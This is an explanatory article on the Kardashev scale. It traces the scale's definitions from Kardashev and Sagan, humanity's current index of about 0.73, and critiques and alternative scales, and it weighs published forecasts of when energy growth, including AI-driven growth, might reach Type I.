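# The Kardashev scale and whether AI-driven industry could capture far more energy this century

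## What is the Kardashev scale, and where does humanity stand on it?

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much power they use. Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer, proposed it in 1964 as part of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In the version most people now use, a Type I civilisation uses 10¹⁶ watts, a Type II roughly the output of a star, and a Type III roughly that of a galaxy. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, a five-hundredth of the Type I figure.

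The scale is now used in arguments about artificial intelligence as well as in astronomy. Some people expect AI and robots to build factories and power plants that double in number every year or faster. Growth at that rate would bring humanity to Type I in about a decade. Whether this happens depends on what physics allows, what an automated economy could build, and what people or AI systems choose to do.

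### Energy, power and primary energy

Energy is the capacity to do work or to heat something, and is measured in joules. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, where one watt is one joule per second. A resting human body uses about 100 watts. Terawatts (TW, 10¹² watts) and petawatts (PW, 10¹⁵ watts) are convenient units for whole economies.

Statisticians usually measure energy use per year, in exajoules (1 EJ is 10¹⁸ joules). The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600.31 EJ. Dividing that by the roughly 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or 19 TW, which is about 2,300 watts per person. Based on the same tables, the average is about 8,600 watts per person in the United States and 450 in Africa.

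These are figures for primary energy, meaning energy as taken from nature, before the losses in power stations, engines and wires. According to a foreword to the Energy Institute review, two-thirds of world supply is wasted as heat. By convention, statisticians count a coal plant by the heat content of its coal, but a solar farm by the electricity it delivers. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, takes 38% as the efficiency of a fossil-fuelled plant. At that efficiency, a unit of electricity from coal adds 2.6 units to primary energy, while a unit from solar adds one. A country could therefore switch from coal to solar, use the same amount of electricity, and see its primary energy fall.

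Totals differ between agencies too. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses an International Energy Agency (IEA) figure of about 620 EJ for 2024, which is higher than the Energy Institute's figure for 2025. The Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels, so it leaves out firewood that households gather for themselves. Both totals are equivalent to roughly 20 TW.

### What Kardashev proposed in 1964

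The ranking was a by-product of Kardashev's five-page paper, "Transmission of information by extraterrestrial civilizations". According to Space.com's explainer *The Kardashev scale*, in most of the paper he calculates how powerful a signal would have to be for the radio astronomers of the day to detect it.

A transmitter that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over an ever larger sphere, so a receiver twice as far away collects a quarter as much. Kardashev divided the power that would reach the receiver by the energy required for each bit of the message to stand out from the noise. Gurses reports that Kardashev set that energy at 100 times the noise temperature multiplied by Boltzmann's constant, which converts a temperature into an energy. The result is a rate in bits per second, which is proportional to the transmitter's power. For a 100-metre dish to pick up a broadcast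 sent in all directions from 1,000 light-years away, the transmitter would need a power of around 10¹⁵ watts, fifty times humanity's total power use today.

So the power at a civilisation's disposal limits how far away anyone could hear it, and Kardashev sorted civilisations accordingly. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, went back to the English translation and quotes the definitions, here with ergs per second converted to watts:

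- Type I: "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth", about 4 × 10¹² W.
- Type II: "a civilization capable of harnessing the energy radiated by its own star", about 4 × 10²⁶ W.
- Type III: a civilisation "in possession of energy on the scale of its own galaxy", about 4 × 10³⁷ W.

In this scheme, Type II and III civilisations transmit, and Type I civilisations like ours listen. Type I described the Earth in 1964 rather than a goal to reach. Humanity has since passed that level and now uses 19 TW, nearly five times Kardashev's figure. Nielsen points out that people often say we have yet to reach Type I, which is the opposite of what Kardashev wrote.

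A few years later, Kardashev explained why astronomers should look for energy in a chapter of Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), a Soviet collection that NASA helped to have translated. He defined a civilisation by its ability to acquire, analyse and apply information, and took the quantity of information and its rate of growth as the main parameters of development. But he argued that the most general mark of a very advanced civilisation would be "the use of mass and energy on a gigantic scale", which a telescope might detect whatever the civilisation was doing. This argument supports using power as a search target, but not necessarily as a measure of how advanced a civilisation is.

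### How Type I moved to 10¹⁶ watts

The decimal figure in use today comes from the American astronomer Carl Sagan, who wanted finer gradations than three types. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016) quotes Sagan's 1973 description of the gap between neighbouring types as "a factor of about ten billion in each instance". That doesn't fit Kardashev's numbers, where the first gap is a factor of 10¹⁴ and the second a factor of 10¹¹. Sagan's gaps are equal only because he set Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, 2,500 times Kardashev's value. Each tenth of a type is then a tenfold increase in power, so Type 1.1 is 10¹⁷ watts. Sagan was still thinking of power for interstellar communication, but later writers applied his numbers to all the power a civilisation uses.

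They also supplied the formula that now goes under Sagan's name. With P as power in watts, the Kardashev index is

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Subtracting 6 sets the zero of the index at 10⁶ watts, or one megawatt, and dividing by 10 makes each whole step of K a factor of 10¹⁰ in power. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which has a logarithm of 13.30, so K = (13.30 − 6)/10 = 0.73. The Energy Institute's more exact figure of 19 TW also rounds to K = 0.73. Kardashev's original power values for Types I, II and III give K = 0.66, 2.06 and 3.16.

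Many authors define Type I in a third way, as the sunlight that reaches a planet. For the Earth that is 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, or K = 1.12. Gurses dates the earliest known instance of this definition to 1994, thirty years after Kardashev's paper, and *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025) credits the idea to Guillermo Lemarchand. The physicist Michio Kaku helped to popularise a similar version, in which a Type I civilisation uses all the sunlight that strikes its planet. The definition is attractive because the types then correspond to a planet, a star and a galaxy, each with a natural limit. But the sunlight threshold is 17 times Sagan's, or four further doublings, and some authors mix the two. Sharma describes Type I as the energy striking a planet from its star, then sets it at about 10¹⁶ watts. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) rejects Kardashev's value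 in favour of the "Earth solar flux", which it gives as 2.1 × 10¹⁶ watts, about an eighth of the sunlight that arrives. *Starry Messages* (2010) gives Kardashev's 4 × 10¹² watts alongside a world consumption of 2 × 10¹³ watts, which would put humanity past Type I. Elsewhere it places the Earth four orders of magnitude short of Type I, which is roughly right only for the sunlight threshold.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) adopts the engineer Robert Zubrin's non-numerical definition of Type I, a civilization's "full mastery of all its planet's resources," and concludes that humanity is nearly there. Depending on whose definition is used, humanity has passed Type I, is close to it, or is short of it by a factor of 500 or nearly 9,000. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) finds that even small differences in how the index K is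 defined put present-day humanity anywhere from 0.55 to 0.76.

Sagan's Type I threshold of 10¹⁶ watts is the most convenient for thinking about growth because it does not change with the planet. However, it is a round number with no physical significance, and *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* cautions against taking the scale's energy values literally. Type II has a firmer physical basis in the Sun's output of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, though other stars' outputs differ. A civilisation that captured all the light of a dim red dwarf would meet Kardashev's verbal definition of Type II but fall well short of his number.

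### Reading an index of 0.73

The world of 1800 used around 0.64 TW, mostly as wood, and already stood at 0.58 on the Kardashev scale. Energy use has since grown thirtyfold, with the addition of coal, oil, gas and nuclear power, but this has raised the index by only 0.15, to 0.73. Sharma describes 0.73 as roughly three-quarters of the way from "a pre-industrial baseline (K = 0)" to the full energy budget of a planet, but that baseline is wrong. K = 0 is one megawatt, which is what ten thousand resting human bodies give off.

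The index behaves this way because K is logarithmic. A tenfold rise in power adds 0.1 to K from any starting level, and a doubling adds 0.03. Gurses estimates that the world's data centres used 0.7% of primary energy in 2025, yet on their own they would score 0.51. Between 2015 and 2025, the Energy Institute's world total rose from 523.8 to 600.3 EJ. That increase of 2.4 TW, more than half of what Kardashev thought the whole world was using in 1964, moved K from 0.722 to 0.728.

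Measured in watts, humanity uses 0.2% of the power of a Type I civilization. Reaching Type I would take a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings (2⁹ = 512). Type II is about 44 doublings from today, 35 of them after Type I. The levels below show the range, including two between present use and Type I.

| Level | Power | K | Multiple of today's use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
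| Today | 20 TW | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten times today | 200 TW | 0.83 | 10 | 3.3 |
| One petawatt | 1 PW | 0.90 | 50 | 5.6 |
| Type I | 10 PW | 1.00 | 500 | 9.0 |
| Type II (the Sun's output) | 4 × 10²⁶ W | 2.06 | 2 × 10¹³ | 44 |

Counting in doublings is useful because anything that grows at a steady percentage rate always takes the same time to double. A quantity that grows continuously at a rate r is multiplied by e^(rt) after t years, where e is about 2.718. It doubles when e^(rt) equals 2, so its doubling time is ln(2)/r, or about 0.69/r years.

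Official statistics report annual growth. An annual rate g corresponds to a continuous rate of ln(1 + g), and the two are nearly equal at a few per cent or less. World energy supply grew by 1.4% a year between 2015 and 2025, according to Energy Institute figures, and at that rate it would double in 50 years. Estimates based on a single year vary considerably. The Energy Institute's 1.7% growth for 2025 would mean doubling in 41 years, while the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports 1.3% growth in demand for the same year, which would mean doubling in 54 years.

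Annual and continuous growth rates differ substantially at the speeds people discuss for an automated economy. An economy that doubles every year has an annual growth rate of 100% but a continuous rate of only 69%. One with a continuous rate of 100% grows 2.7-fold in a year and doubles about every eight months. "100% growth" alone can mean either, so comparing doubling times is safer.

If the growth rate holds, the time to reach any level in the table is the number of doublings times the doubling time. Type I is nine years away at one doubling a year, and ninety years away at one a decade. Each doubling takes the same time but adds twice as much power as the one before. The first adds 20 TW, about as much as the world has built up over its whole history, and the ninth adds about 5 PW, roughly 250 times as much.

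## Is energy use a good measure of a civilisation?

Power is convenient for comparing civilisations because a watt is the same in all of them. Whether it shows how advanced a civilisation is depends on what "advanced" means. Kardashev wanted to know which civilisations a radio telescope might detect, and power is relevant to that. Later writers have used his scale to rank technology in general, or as a target for humanity, and most objections are to these uses.

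### Wasteful and efficient societies

A civilisation that wastes most of its energy gets the same Kardashev score as one that puts the same power to good use. In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich (2026) credits this objection to Sagan and calls power "dimensionally incomplete" as a measure of advancement because it leaves out what the energy accomplishes.

Computing shows how much this can matter. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, drew 150 kilowatts and did 5,000 ten-digit additions a second. A ten-digit number holds about 33 bits (binary digits), so each bit of the result took 0.9 joules. El Capitan, the supercomputer that led the world rankings through 2025, draws 29.7 megawatts and does 1.81 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit. Gurses makes this comparison and adds the losses in power stations and wires, which were larger in 1950. The primary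 energy used per bit fell from 3.2 joules to 5.9 × 10⁻¹³ joules, a factor of about five trillion.

Between 1950 and 2025, the world's power use rose only sixfold, from 3.2 to 19 TW, raising K from 0.65 to 0.73. If humanity had spent all its energy on computing in both years, its computing output would have grown by a factor of 3 × 10¹³. On a logarithmic scale, the rise in power accounts for 6% of that growth, and more efficient computers account for the rest. K depends only on power use, so it would not have changed if power use had stayed flat after 1950 while engineers invented the same computers.

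K also doesn't show how a civilisation divides its power among different uses. Sharma calculates how much computing a civilisation does by multiplying its power by the share used for computing and by the number of operations per joule. With the same hardware, a civilisation that used 10% of its 20 TW for computing would do as much computing as a Type I civilisation that used 0.02% of its power.

*Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, by the astronomer M. M. Ćirković, considers an extreme case from a Greg Egan novel: a society of uploaded minds that lives in tiny, very efficient computers and gives off almost no detectable heat. It could carry out engineering on an astronomical scale but has no wish to. Ćirković replies that such cases are too rare and bizarre to spoil the scale for practical use, and finds it striking how few of them anyone has thought of. But the number of exceptions writers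 have imagined isn't strong evidence of how common they are.

A better reply, from physics, is that efficiency can't improve forever. Erasing one bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature at which the heat finally leaves. This minimum, the Landauer limit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Gurses estimates that today's logic gates use about 500,000 times that much primary energy. Once ordinary gates reached the limit, more computing would require more power or somewhere colder to send the heat. Reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits, could go below the limit but needs more hardware and runs more slowly. Power therefore eventually becomes the constraint on ordinary computing, but for now there is more to gain from efficiency, which could improve by a factor of 500,000, than from the 500-fold increase in power that separates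 humanity from Type I.

### Adding efficiency to the scale

Gurses proposes adding an efficiency index to K:

B = (1/10) log₁₀(ε₀/ε)

ε is the energy per operation, and ε₀ is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, the Landauer limit at the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space. A tenfold gain in efficiency therefore raises the total as much as a tenfold gain in power. Humanity's logic gates have B = −0.78, for a total of −0.05. The total is −0.63 for storing data on solid-state drives and 0.27 for building proteins from designed genes, which cells do very efficiently. Gurses takes a civilisation's highest total as its overall capacity, so humanity is ranked by its protein synthesis. That seems an odd way to rank an industrial society, although the separate scores are informative.

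Gurovich's alternative is the Kardashev–Sagan–Nakamoto model, named partly after the inventor of Bitcoin. Computers on the Bitcoin network compete by repeating a standard calculation called a hash, and Gurovich divides the world's power use by the number of hashes per second. In 2024, the world used 20.16 TW and the network computed 6.2 × 10²⁰ hashes per second, which gives about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules per hash. A civilisation would reach Type II when this ratio approached the thermodynamic minimum energy per hash, whether or not it had captured the output of a star.

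The ratio isn't a good measure of efficiency. It has fallen by 14 orders of magnitude since 2009, almost entirely because the number of hashes has grown. Because Bitcoin uses a tiny part of the world's power, miners could nearly halve the ratio by doubling their stock of identical machines, without any machine becoming more efficient. If people lost interest in Bitcoin, humanity would appear to regress. Gurovich accepts that a permanent decline in mining would undermine the measure, and that dividing by the world's total computing would give a different history.

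*Qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* (2020) suggests using two parameters, the quantity of energy available and the quality of its use. Keeping them separate avoids having to decide how much efficiency is worth a given amount of power.

### Knowledge, small-scale control and durability

Kardashev and Sagan both thought that information mattered as well as energy. Robert Gray, who has searched for radio signals from other worlds, describes Sagan's information index in an essay for the website Centauri Dreams. The index starts at 10⁶ bits, roughly the content of one book, and each tenfold increase adds 0.1 when it is written in the same decimal form as K. In 1973 Sagan put humanity at 0.8 or 0.9. Gray quotes more recent estimates of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ bits, depending on whether video and computer storage are counted as well as text. He converts these to 1.2 to 1.5, although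 the formula gives 1.9 for the upper figure.

Humanity is already past Type 1 on this index, but mostly because it stores so much video. A second of high-definition video takes up several megabits, as much as several books. Bits are easy to count, but the count rises whether people store a new theory or another copy of a film.

The British physicist John Barrow proposed in 1998 to rank civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. He reasoned that working on a large scale takes huge amounts of energy, while working on small things had proved cheaper. Barrow and Gurses place humanity quite differently on the scale:

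| Level | What the civilisation can manipulate | Barrow on humanity | Gurses on humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of its own size | Reached long ago | Reached |
| II-minus | Genes | Reached "in several respects" | Reached |
| III-minus | Molecules and their bonds | Some abilities | Reached |
| IV-minus | Single atoms | Only just begun | Reached in the laboratory |
| V-minus | Atomic nuclei | "Struggling to maintain" it | Reached in the laboratory |
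| VI-minus | Elementary particles | Not yet | Reached in the laboratory |
| Ω-minus | Space and time | Not reached | Not reached |

Gurses and Barrow disagree mainly about what counts as control. Gurses accepts a laboratory experiment that sets the spin of a single electron, while Barrow has in mind organising whole populations of particles. But Barrow's scale does capture miniaturisation, which K misses. Gurses estimates that miniaturisation accounts for about 4.4 to 5.4 of the 11.7 orders of magnitude by which the energy of a switching event has fallen since 1950. Ćirković recommends using the two scales together.

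Neither scale shows whether a civilisation will last. The futurist Zoltán Galántai rejected Kardashev's classification in 2007 and proposed ranking civilisations by the disasters they could survive, from those that a local disaster would destroy to those immune to every threat. Humanity is clearly between these extremes, since it lives on every continent but remains vulnerable to larger disasters. Ćirković objects that nobody could observe such robustness from a distance. He adds that Galántai's higher levels require spreading through space and using more resources, so the ranking resembles Kardashev's. That is a fair point about the higher levels, but a planet-bound society could raise its power use a hundredfold while becoming more fragile.

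Planets also vary in how much power they offer, a problem Zubrin addresses by defining Type I as mastery of all a planet's resources. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, which adopts this definition, estimates that photosynthesis produces about 200 TW of chemical energy, ten times humanity's total. Plants and algae therefore outrank human civilisation on power alone, but not on Zubrin's definition. However, nobody has said how to measure mastery, so it is hard to tell how far away the threshold is or how fast anyone is approaching it.

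Gray's own extended scale still uses power as the measure. He defines Type 0 as the zero point of Sagan's formula, one megawatt, because a civilisation with only that much power could not signal to other stars. He also adds Type 4 at 10⁴⁶ watts, roughly the output of all the stars in the observable universe. These additions make the scale more complete but don't resolve any of the objections above.

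*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) lists several of these alternatives and calls the Kardashev levels crude, but finds "no obvious better replacement". Ćirković's main argument for keeping them is the one Kardashev gave in 1971, that astronomers could detect large-scale energy use. This argument works best for waste heat. For deliberate signals, Gray calculates that a 500-metre antenna pointed at one star would need only about 10⁸ watts, a tenth of a large power plant's output, compared with 10¹⁵ watts for a detectable broadcast in all directions. Detectability is also no reason to use the scale to measure progress on Earth, where much better information is available than telescopes could provide.

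### The luminosity limit

Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, keep Kardashev's levels but define them by both energy use and the size of the region a civilisation occupies. They argue that people who use the scale often assume these grow together. They plot the two on separate axes, measuring the region by the radius within which a civilisation can obtain resources, even if nobody lives in most of it. Type I is 3 × 10²³ joules a year within the radius of the Earth, Type II is 3 × 10³³ within that of the solar system, and Type III is 3 × 10⁴³ within that of the galaxy.

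A line fitted to these levels gives what they call the luminosity limit:

E_max ≈ 10^13.4 × R^1.5

where E_max is in joules per year and R is in metres. They treat it as a ceiling on the starlight that a civilisation could harvest within a given region. Nothing forces a civilisation to follow the line as it grows. It could spread out while its energy use stayed the same, or use more energy without spreading. Humanity today is about 500 times below the line, and so far below it that settling Mars would make little difference to K. All ten of the scenarios they consider for Earth a thousand years from now are below the line too.

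Haqq-Misra and colleagues add that no civilisation living on starlight could operate exactly at the limit, because the second law of thermodynamics means that any process yields less useful energy than it takes in. This restricts how much work a civilisation can get from starlight, but not how much starlight it can collect. Since K usually counts energy before losses, a civilisation could reach the Type II threshold and still waste most of the energy it captured.

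The formula is only a rough guide. Sagan set the Type I level at a round number, and the Earth receives 17 times that much power from sunlight. The formula can be much further off between the levels it was fitted to. A complete shell of solar collectors around the Sun at the Earth's distance would capture the Sun's full output of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about 8,000 times the formula's limit for that radius. The power available depends on whether the region contains a star and how much of its light the collectors intercept. The limit also applies only to starlight. Haqq-Misra and colleagues discuss civilisations that could exceed it by taking matter directly from stars and using it as fuel.

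Separating growth in power from expansion into space is still useful, because either could happen without the other. A 500-fold increase in power could take place entirely on Earth, but only if the planet could shed the heat.

### The scale as a goal

Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, has said several times that he wants humanity to become at least a Type II civilisation. In 2026 Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* argued that this treats a crude guide to what is possible as a goal. Its main objection is that the scale favours expansion, when a civilisation should care more about how long it lasts. A rush to put infrastructure in orbit could set off the Kessler syndrome, a chain of collisions that makes low Earth orbit unusable. Plans to send a million people to Mars include little on how to keep them healthy and happy. The scale also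 leaves out art, society and people's understanding of themselves.

These are good reasons not to aim at a higher K for its own sake. Some of the article's practical objections are weaker. One is that fusion could meet any need now conceivable without anyone enclosing a star, but on Sagan's version of the scale a watt from fusion counts the same as a watt from sunlight. Another is that electricity collected around a star is of limited use unless someone can store or transmit it. That would be a serious problem for powering homes on Earth, but less so for computers in orbit, which could use the electricity on the spot and send back only data.

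Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, suggest that civilisations may have little choice about climbing the scale. They applied a voltage to silver particles in alcohol, and the particles linked into conducting chains. When they connected two samples in parallel, usually only one formed a chain that carried a large current, because that chain lowered the voltage across the other sample. They take this as support for a proposed law that systems follow the paths that use up available energy fastest, and speculate that the same law drives civilisations up the Kardashev scale. They acknowledge that physicists dispute such principles. An experiment with silver particles is also weak evidence about societies, which can pass laws and change their minds. Even if the tendency were real, it would not make higher energy use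 desirable.

Power limits how much physical work a civilisation can do. Lifting a tonne by one kilometre takes at least 9.8 million joules, however good the machine. With the same methods, a society with 500 times the power could lift, smelt or compute up to 500 times as much, so K is relevant to what an automated economy could build. But K doesn't measure whether the work is worth doing, since a civilisation could reach Type I by pumping water uphill and letting it run down again. It also doesn't measure who benefits. Sharma estimates that a Type I civilisation giving 1% of its power to computing would have very roughly one human brain's worth of computing for each of ten billion people, but the average would be the same if a few companies owned nearly all of it.

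## When would past growth rates take us to Type I?

At the growth rates of the past two centuries, humanity would reach Type I between about 2290 and 2700. The range is wide because energy use has grown much faster in some periods than in others, and small differences in growth rate compound over centuries. Energy use has never grown for fifty years at the rate needed to reach Type I by 2100.

### Energy use since 1800

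Historians have to estimate how much firewood people burned in 1800 because nobody metered it. The 0.64 TW given earlier for that year is about 5,600 terawatt-hours (one terawatt running all year delivers 8,766). Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000* gives a lower estimate, 305 million tonnes of oil equivalent, or 0.40 TW. Our World in Data's *Energy mix* (2026) uses estimates by the energy historian Vaclav Smil for the years before 1965, and mainly Energy Institute statistics after that.

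| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.9% | 75 years |
| 1850–1900 | 1.6% | 42 years |
| 1900–1950 | 1.4% | 51 years |
| 1950–1960 | 4.4% | 16 years |
| 1965–2024 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| 2015–2025 | 1.4% | 50 years |

The rates up to 1960 come from the totals in Encyclopédie de l'énergie, the rate for 1965–2024 from the data Gurovich analysed, and the latest rate from the Energy Institute. If the higher estimate for 1800 is right, average growth from 1800 to 1950 was about 1.1% a year instead of 1.3%. Either way, growth was much faster after the Second World War than before it, and has since slowed.

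Our World in Data's *Energy Production and Consumption* (2020) reports that global energy use has risen for more than half a century, except in the early 1980s, 2009 and 2020, and puts recent growth at 1% to 2% a year. IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* lists electric vehicles and data centres among the causes of rising electricity demand.

Much of the slowdown is in rich countries. According to Our World in Data, energy use is falling in many countries, particularly richer ones trying to improve efficiency, and rising where incomes and populations are growing quickly. Oil consumption also grew more slowly in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than elsewhere in 2025, by 0.4% compared with 2%, according to the Energy Institute.

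Population growth also explains a large part of the postwar rise in energy use. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2060*, report that the world's population grew from 3.68 billion in 1970 to 7.76 billion five decades later, or about 1.5% a year. They also report that energy use grew 2.43% a year between 1965 and 2020. Energy use per person therefore grew less than 1% a year over roughly the same period.

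### Why economies can outgrow their energy use

Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses per unit of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services it produces. If GDP grows by 3% a year and intensity falls by 1%, energy use grows by about 2%.

The Energy Institute reports that world energy demand increased sixfold over the past 75 years, while the world economy grew 14-fold. Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, therefore fell by 57%. On average, the economy grew by about 3.6% a year and energy use by 2.4%, while intensity fell by 1.1%. Economists call this relative decoupling, because energy use rose more slowly than GDP. Absolute decoupling means GDP rises while energy use stays flat or falls. Many rich countries have managed this in recent years, but the world as a whole has not.

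National figures can exaggerate the change. A country that closes its steelworks and imports steel instead uses less energy at home, but the energy needed to make its steel counts towards another country's total. World figures don't have this problem, so the 57% fall is real, but it is much smaller than the 14-fold increase in the economy.

Energy intensity fell partly because less energy was wasted on the way to the user. Smil's *Energy and Civilization* (2017) puts the average efficiency of the world's energy use at no more than 20% in 1900, more than 35% by 1950 and 50% by 2015. His figure for recent years compares primary supply with the energy that reaches users, so it leaves out further losses in engines and appliances. The rise from 35% to 50% accounts for roughly two-fifths of the fall in intensity since 1950. The rest must have come from better machines, a shift towards services,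 and products that became more valuable without taking more energy to make.

Efficiency can't rise above 100%, so on Smil's measure it could at most double again. GDP has no such obvious ceiling, because people can value a better drug or film more even if it took no more energy to produce. So even if AI made GDP grow very fast, energy use wouldn't necessarily grow as fast.

In practice, GDP and energy use have still moved closely together. Zhang and colleagues trained a statistical model on data from 66 countries and measured how much each input contributed to its estimates of energy use. GDP contributed 6.4 times as much as population, which came second. They add that researchers still disagree about whether more energy allows an economy to grow or a richer population buys more energy.

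### Published dates for Type I

If power use grew steadily from 20 TW in 2026, it would reach the Type I level in about 2650 at 1% a year, 2340 at 2%, and 2236 at 3%. Most published forecasts are based on one such rate, with adjustments.

Kardashev assumed that energy use would grow 1% a year. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* quotes the 1964 passage in which he calculated that humanity's energy use would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years and the output of 10¹¹ such stars in 5,800 years. The arithmetic is right, since growing from 4 × 10¹² to 4 × 10²⁶ watts, a factor of 10¹⁴, takes about 3,240 years at 1% a year. Kardashev admitted that the results seemed "inordinately high" but saw no reason for growth to slow much.

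According to Gurovich, Kardashev's paper also cites Palmer Putnam's projection of 3% to 4% growth a year for the following sixty years, so the 1% was a cautious assumption for the very long run. Starting from Kardashev's figure of 4 TW, 1% growth would have led to 7 TW in 2024, and Putnam's range to 24 to 42 TW. The actual figure was 19 to 20 TW.

Michio Kaku expected humanity to reach Type I in 100 to 200 years if energy use grew about 3% a year. At that rate, reaching Type I would take about 200 years if it means 10¹⁶ watts, and about 300 years by Kaku's own threshold, which is based on sunlight.

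Jiang, Feng and colleagues, in *Avoiding the Great Filter* (2022), cite both Kaku's estimate and a later one of 2347, which they consider too simple and somewhat optimistic. They instead project each energy source separately. They assume that fossil fuel use grows until 2030 and then falls by 99% by 2050, in line with international climate goals, and that renewable energy keeps growing at 2.17% a year, its average since 1971. Nuclear power grew by an average of 7.53% a year between 1971 and 2018 but only 0.55% a year between 1998 and 2017, so they use 2.47%, from the IEA's most favourable scenario. On these assumptions, humanity reaches Type I in 2371.

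Much of the wait comes from the fall in fossil fuels that Jiang and colleagues project. In their model, the world loses most of its energy supply by 2050 without fully replacing it, then grows again from a smaller base. If the whole of the 2018 energy supply had grown at the rates they chose for nuclear and renewable energy, it would have reached Type I between about 2275 and 2310. The fall in fossil fuels hasn't begun. The Energy Institute reports that they still provided 86% of supply in 2025 and that their use was growing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their date may be too early because a growth rate of 2.47% is ambitious. The date also depends on steady growth for three and a half centuries, and small differences in the rate matter over that long. Starting from 20 TW, annual growth of 2.5% reaches Type I 62 years sooner than growth of 2%.

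In 2025 Jiang and Prithwis Das moved the date to about 2271 in *From Earthbound to Stars*. This forecast is much less reliable. They ran four simulations, with two thresholds for Type I and two growth rates for nuclear power:

| Type I threshold | Nuclear growth of 1.04% | Nuclear growth of 1.57% |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ watts | 2944 | 2636 |
| 2.03 × 10¹⁷ watts | 3235 | 2271 |

With nuclear growth of 1.57%, Jiang and Das have humanity reaching the higher threshold 365 years before the lower one, which is impossible if energy use is rising. They attribute this to a higher average growth rate for the higher threshold, but their table lists the same rate for both. Their formula doesn't reproduce these dates either. In it, renewable energy grows by about 4% a year, and with the central values, renewables alone would pass 10¹⁶ watts in about 2256 and the higher threshold in about 2331. The uncertainty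 they give for one coefficient could move both dates by 80 years in either direction.

Zhang and colleagues projected energy use from GDP, population and climate instead of assuming a growth rate. They related these variables to each country's energy use with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the estimates of many decision trees. They then fed in existing projections of the variables for 42 countries and scaled the results up to the world. The model projects world energy use of 928 to 940 EJ in 2060, which is about 30 TW, or a K of 0.747. Continuing the trend to 2100 gives 34 TW, or a K of 0.753. They conclude that reaching Type I may take millennia on the present course.

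The model fits past data closely, with an R² of 0.991 on data held back from training (1 would be perfect), but this is weak evidence that it can forecast an economy unlike any in the data. A standard random forest averages values it was trained on, so it can't predict that a country will use more energy than the largest user in its training set. Extrapolating from 42 countries to the world adds more uncertainty, which reaches 50% by about 2045.

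Zhang and colleagues also tried a scenario in which fusion power arrives around 2060 and has the same effect on K as the Second Industrial Revolution, the spread of electricity and heavy industry from the late nineteenth century. Even then, K reaches only 0.772 in 2100, or 52 TW, which is less than a hundredth of Type I.

These papers use official projections for 2050 mainly to describe the energy mix. *From Earthbound to Stars* cites an IEA projection that renewables will supply over 60% of the world's energy by then. That shift would greatly reduce emissions but wouldn't necessarily change K much. If total supply keeps growing at 1.4% a year, as it did over the past decade, it will reach about 27 TW in 2050, for a K of 0.74.

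### Does the record rule out exponential growth?

Gurovich (2026) tested Kardashev's 1% growth rate against world energy data for 1965 to 2024, during which power use rose from 4.95 to 20.16 TW. An exponential curve with an adjustable growth rate fitted best at 2.01% a year, with a 95% interval of 1.94% to 2.08%. A straight line rising by 0.244 TW a year fitted equally well. The line scored 5.5 points better on WAIC, a measure of how well a model should predict new data, but the standard error of that difference was 18, too large to conclude that either model is better.

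Gurovich concludes from this that humanity is very unlikely to reach Type II by increasing its energy use. Linear growth would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years to get there, roughly 100,000 times the age of the universe. Exponential growth would get there around the year 3547, but Gurovich argues that waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable long before then.

The test does show that growth since 1965 has been faster than 1%. But faster growth brings Type II closer, and the fitted curve reaches it about 1,600 years before Kardashev's does. The test is also harsh, because Kardashev chose 1% as a cautious average over thousands of years.

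The data do not show that growth is linear. Gurovich acknowledges that the two curves are statistically indistinguishable, yet elsewhere treats "sub-exponential" growth as established. The growth rates themselves are better evidence of a slowdown. Adding 0.244 TW a year meant growth of 4.9% in 1965 but only 1.2% in 2024, and the Energy Institute figures show almost exactly that annual addition between 2015 and 2025. Growth in recent decades looks closer to a straight line than to a steady percentage.

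But sixty years of data can't show what will happen over 10¹⁵ years. A line fitted to those sixty years gives an absurd answer when extended that far, which suggests that it shouldn't be. The waste-heat argument doesn't depend on the statistics, but it applies to energy used on Earth, whereas a civilisation would have to collect a star's output in space.

Gurovich has two further objections to exponential growth. Energy use fell in some years, which a curve that always rises can't reproduce, and good and bad years tend to cluster instead of occurring independently. Both observations are true, but neither rules out a long-run exponential trend. A country's economy can shrink in a recession, take several years to recover, and still double every generation.

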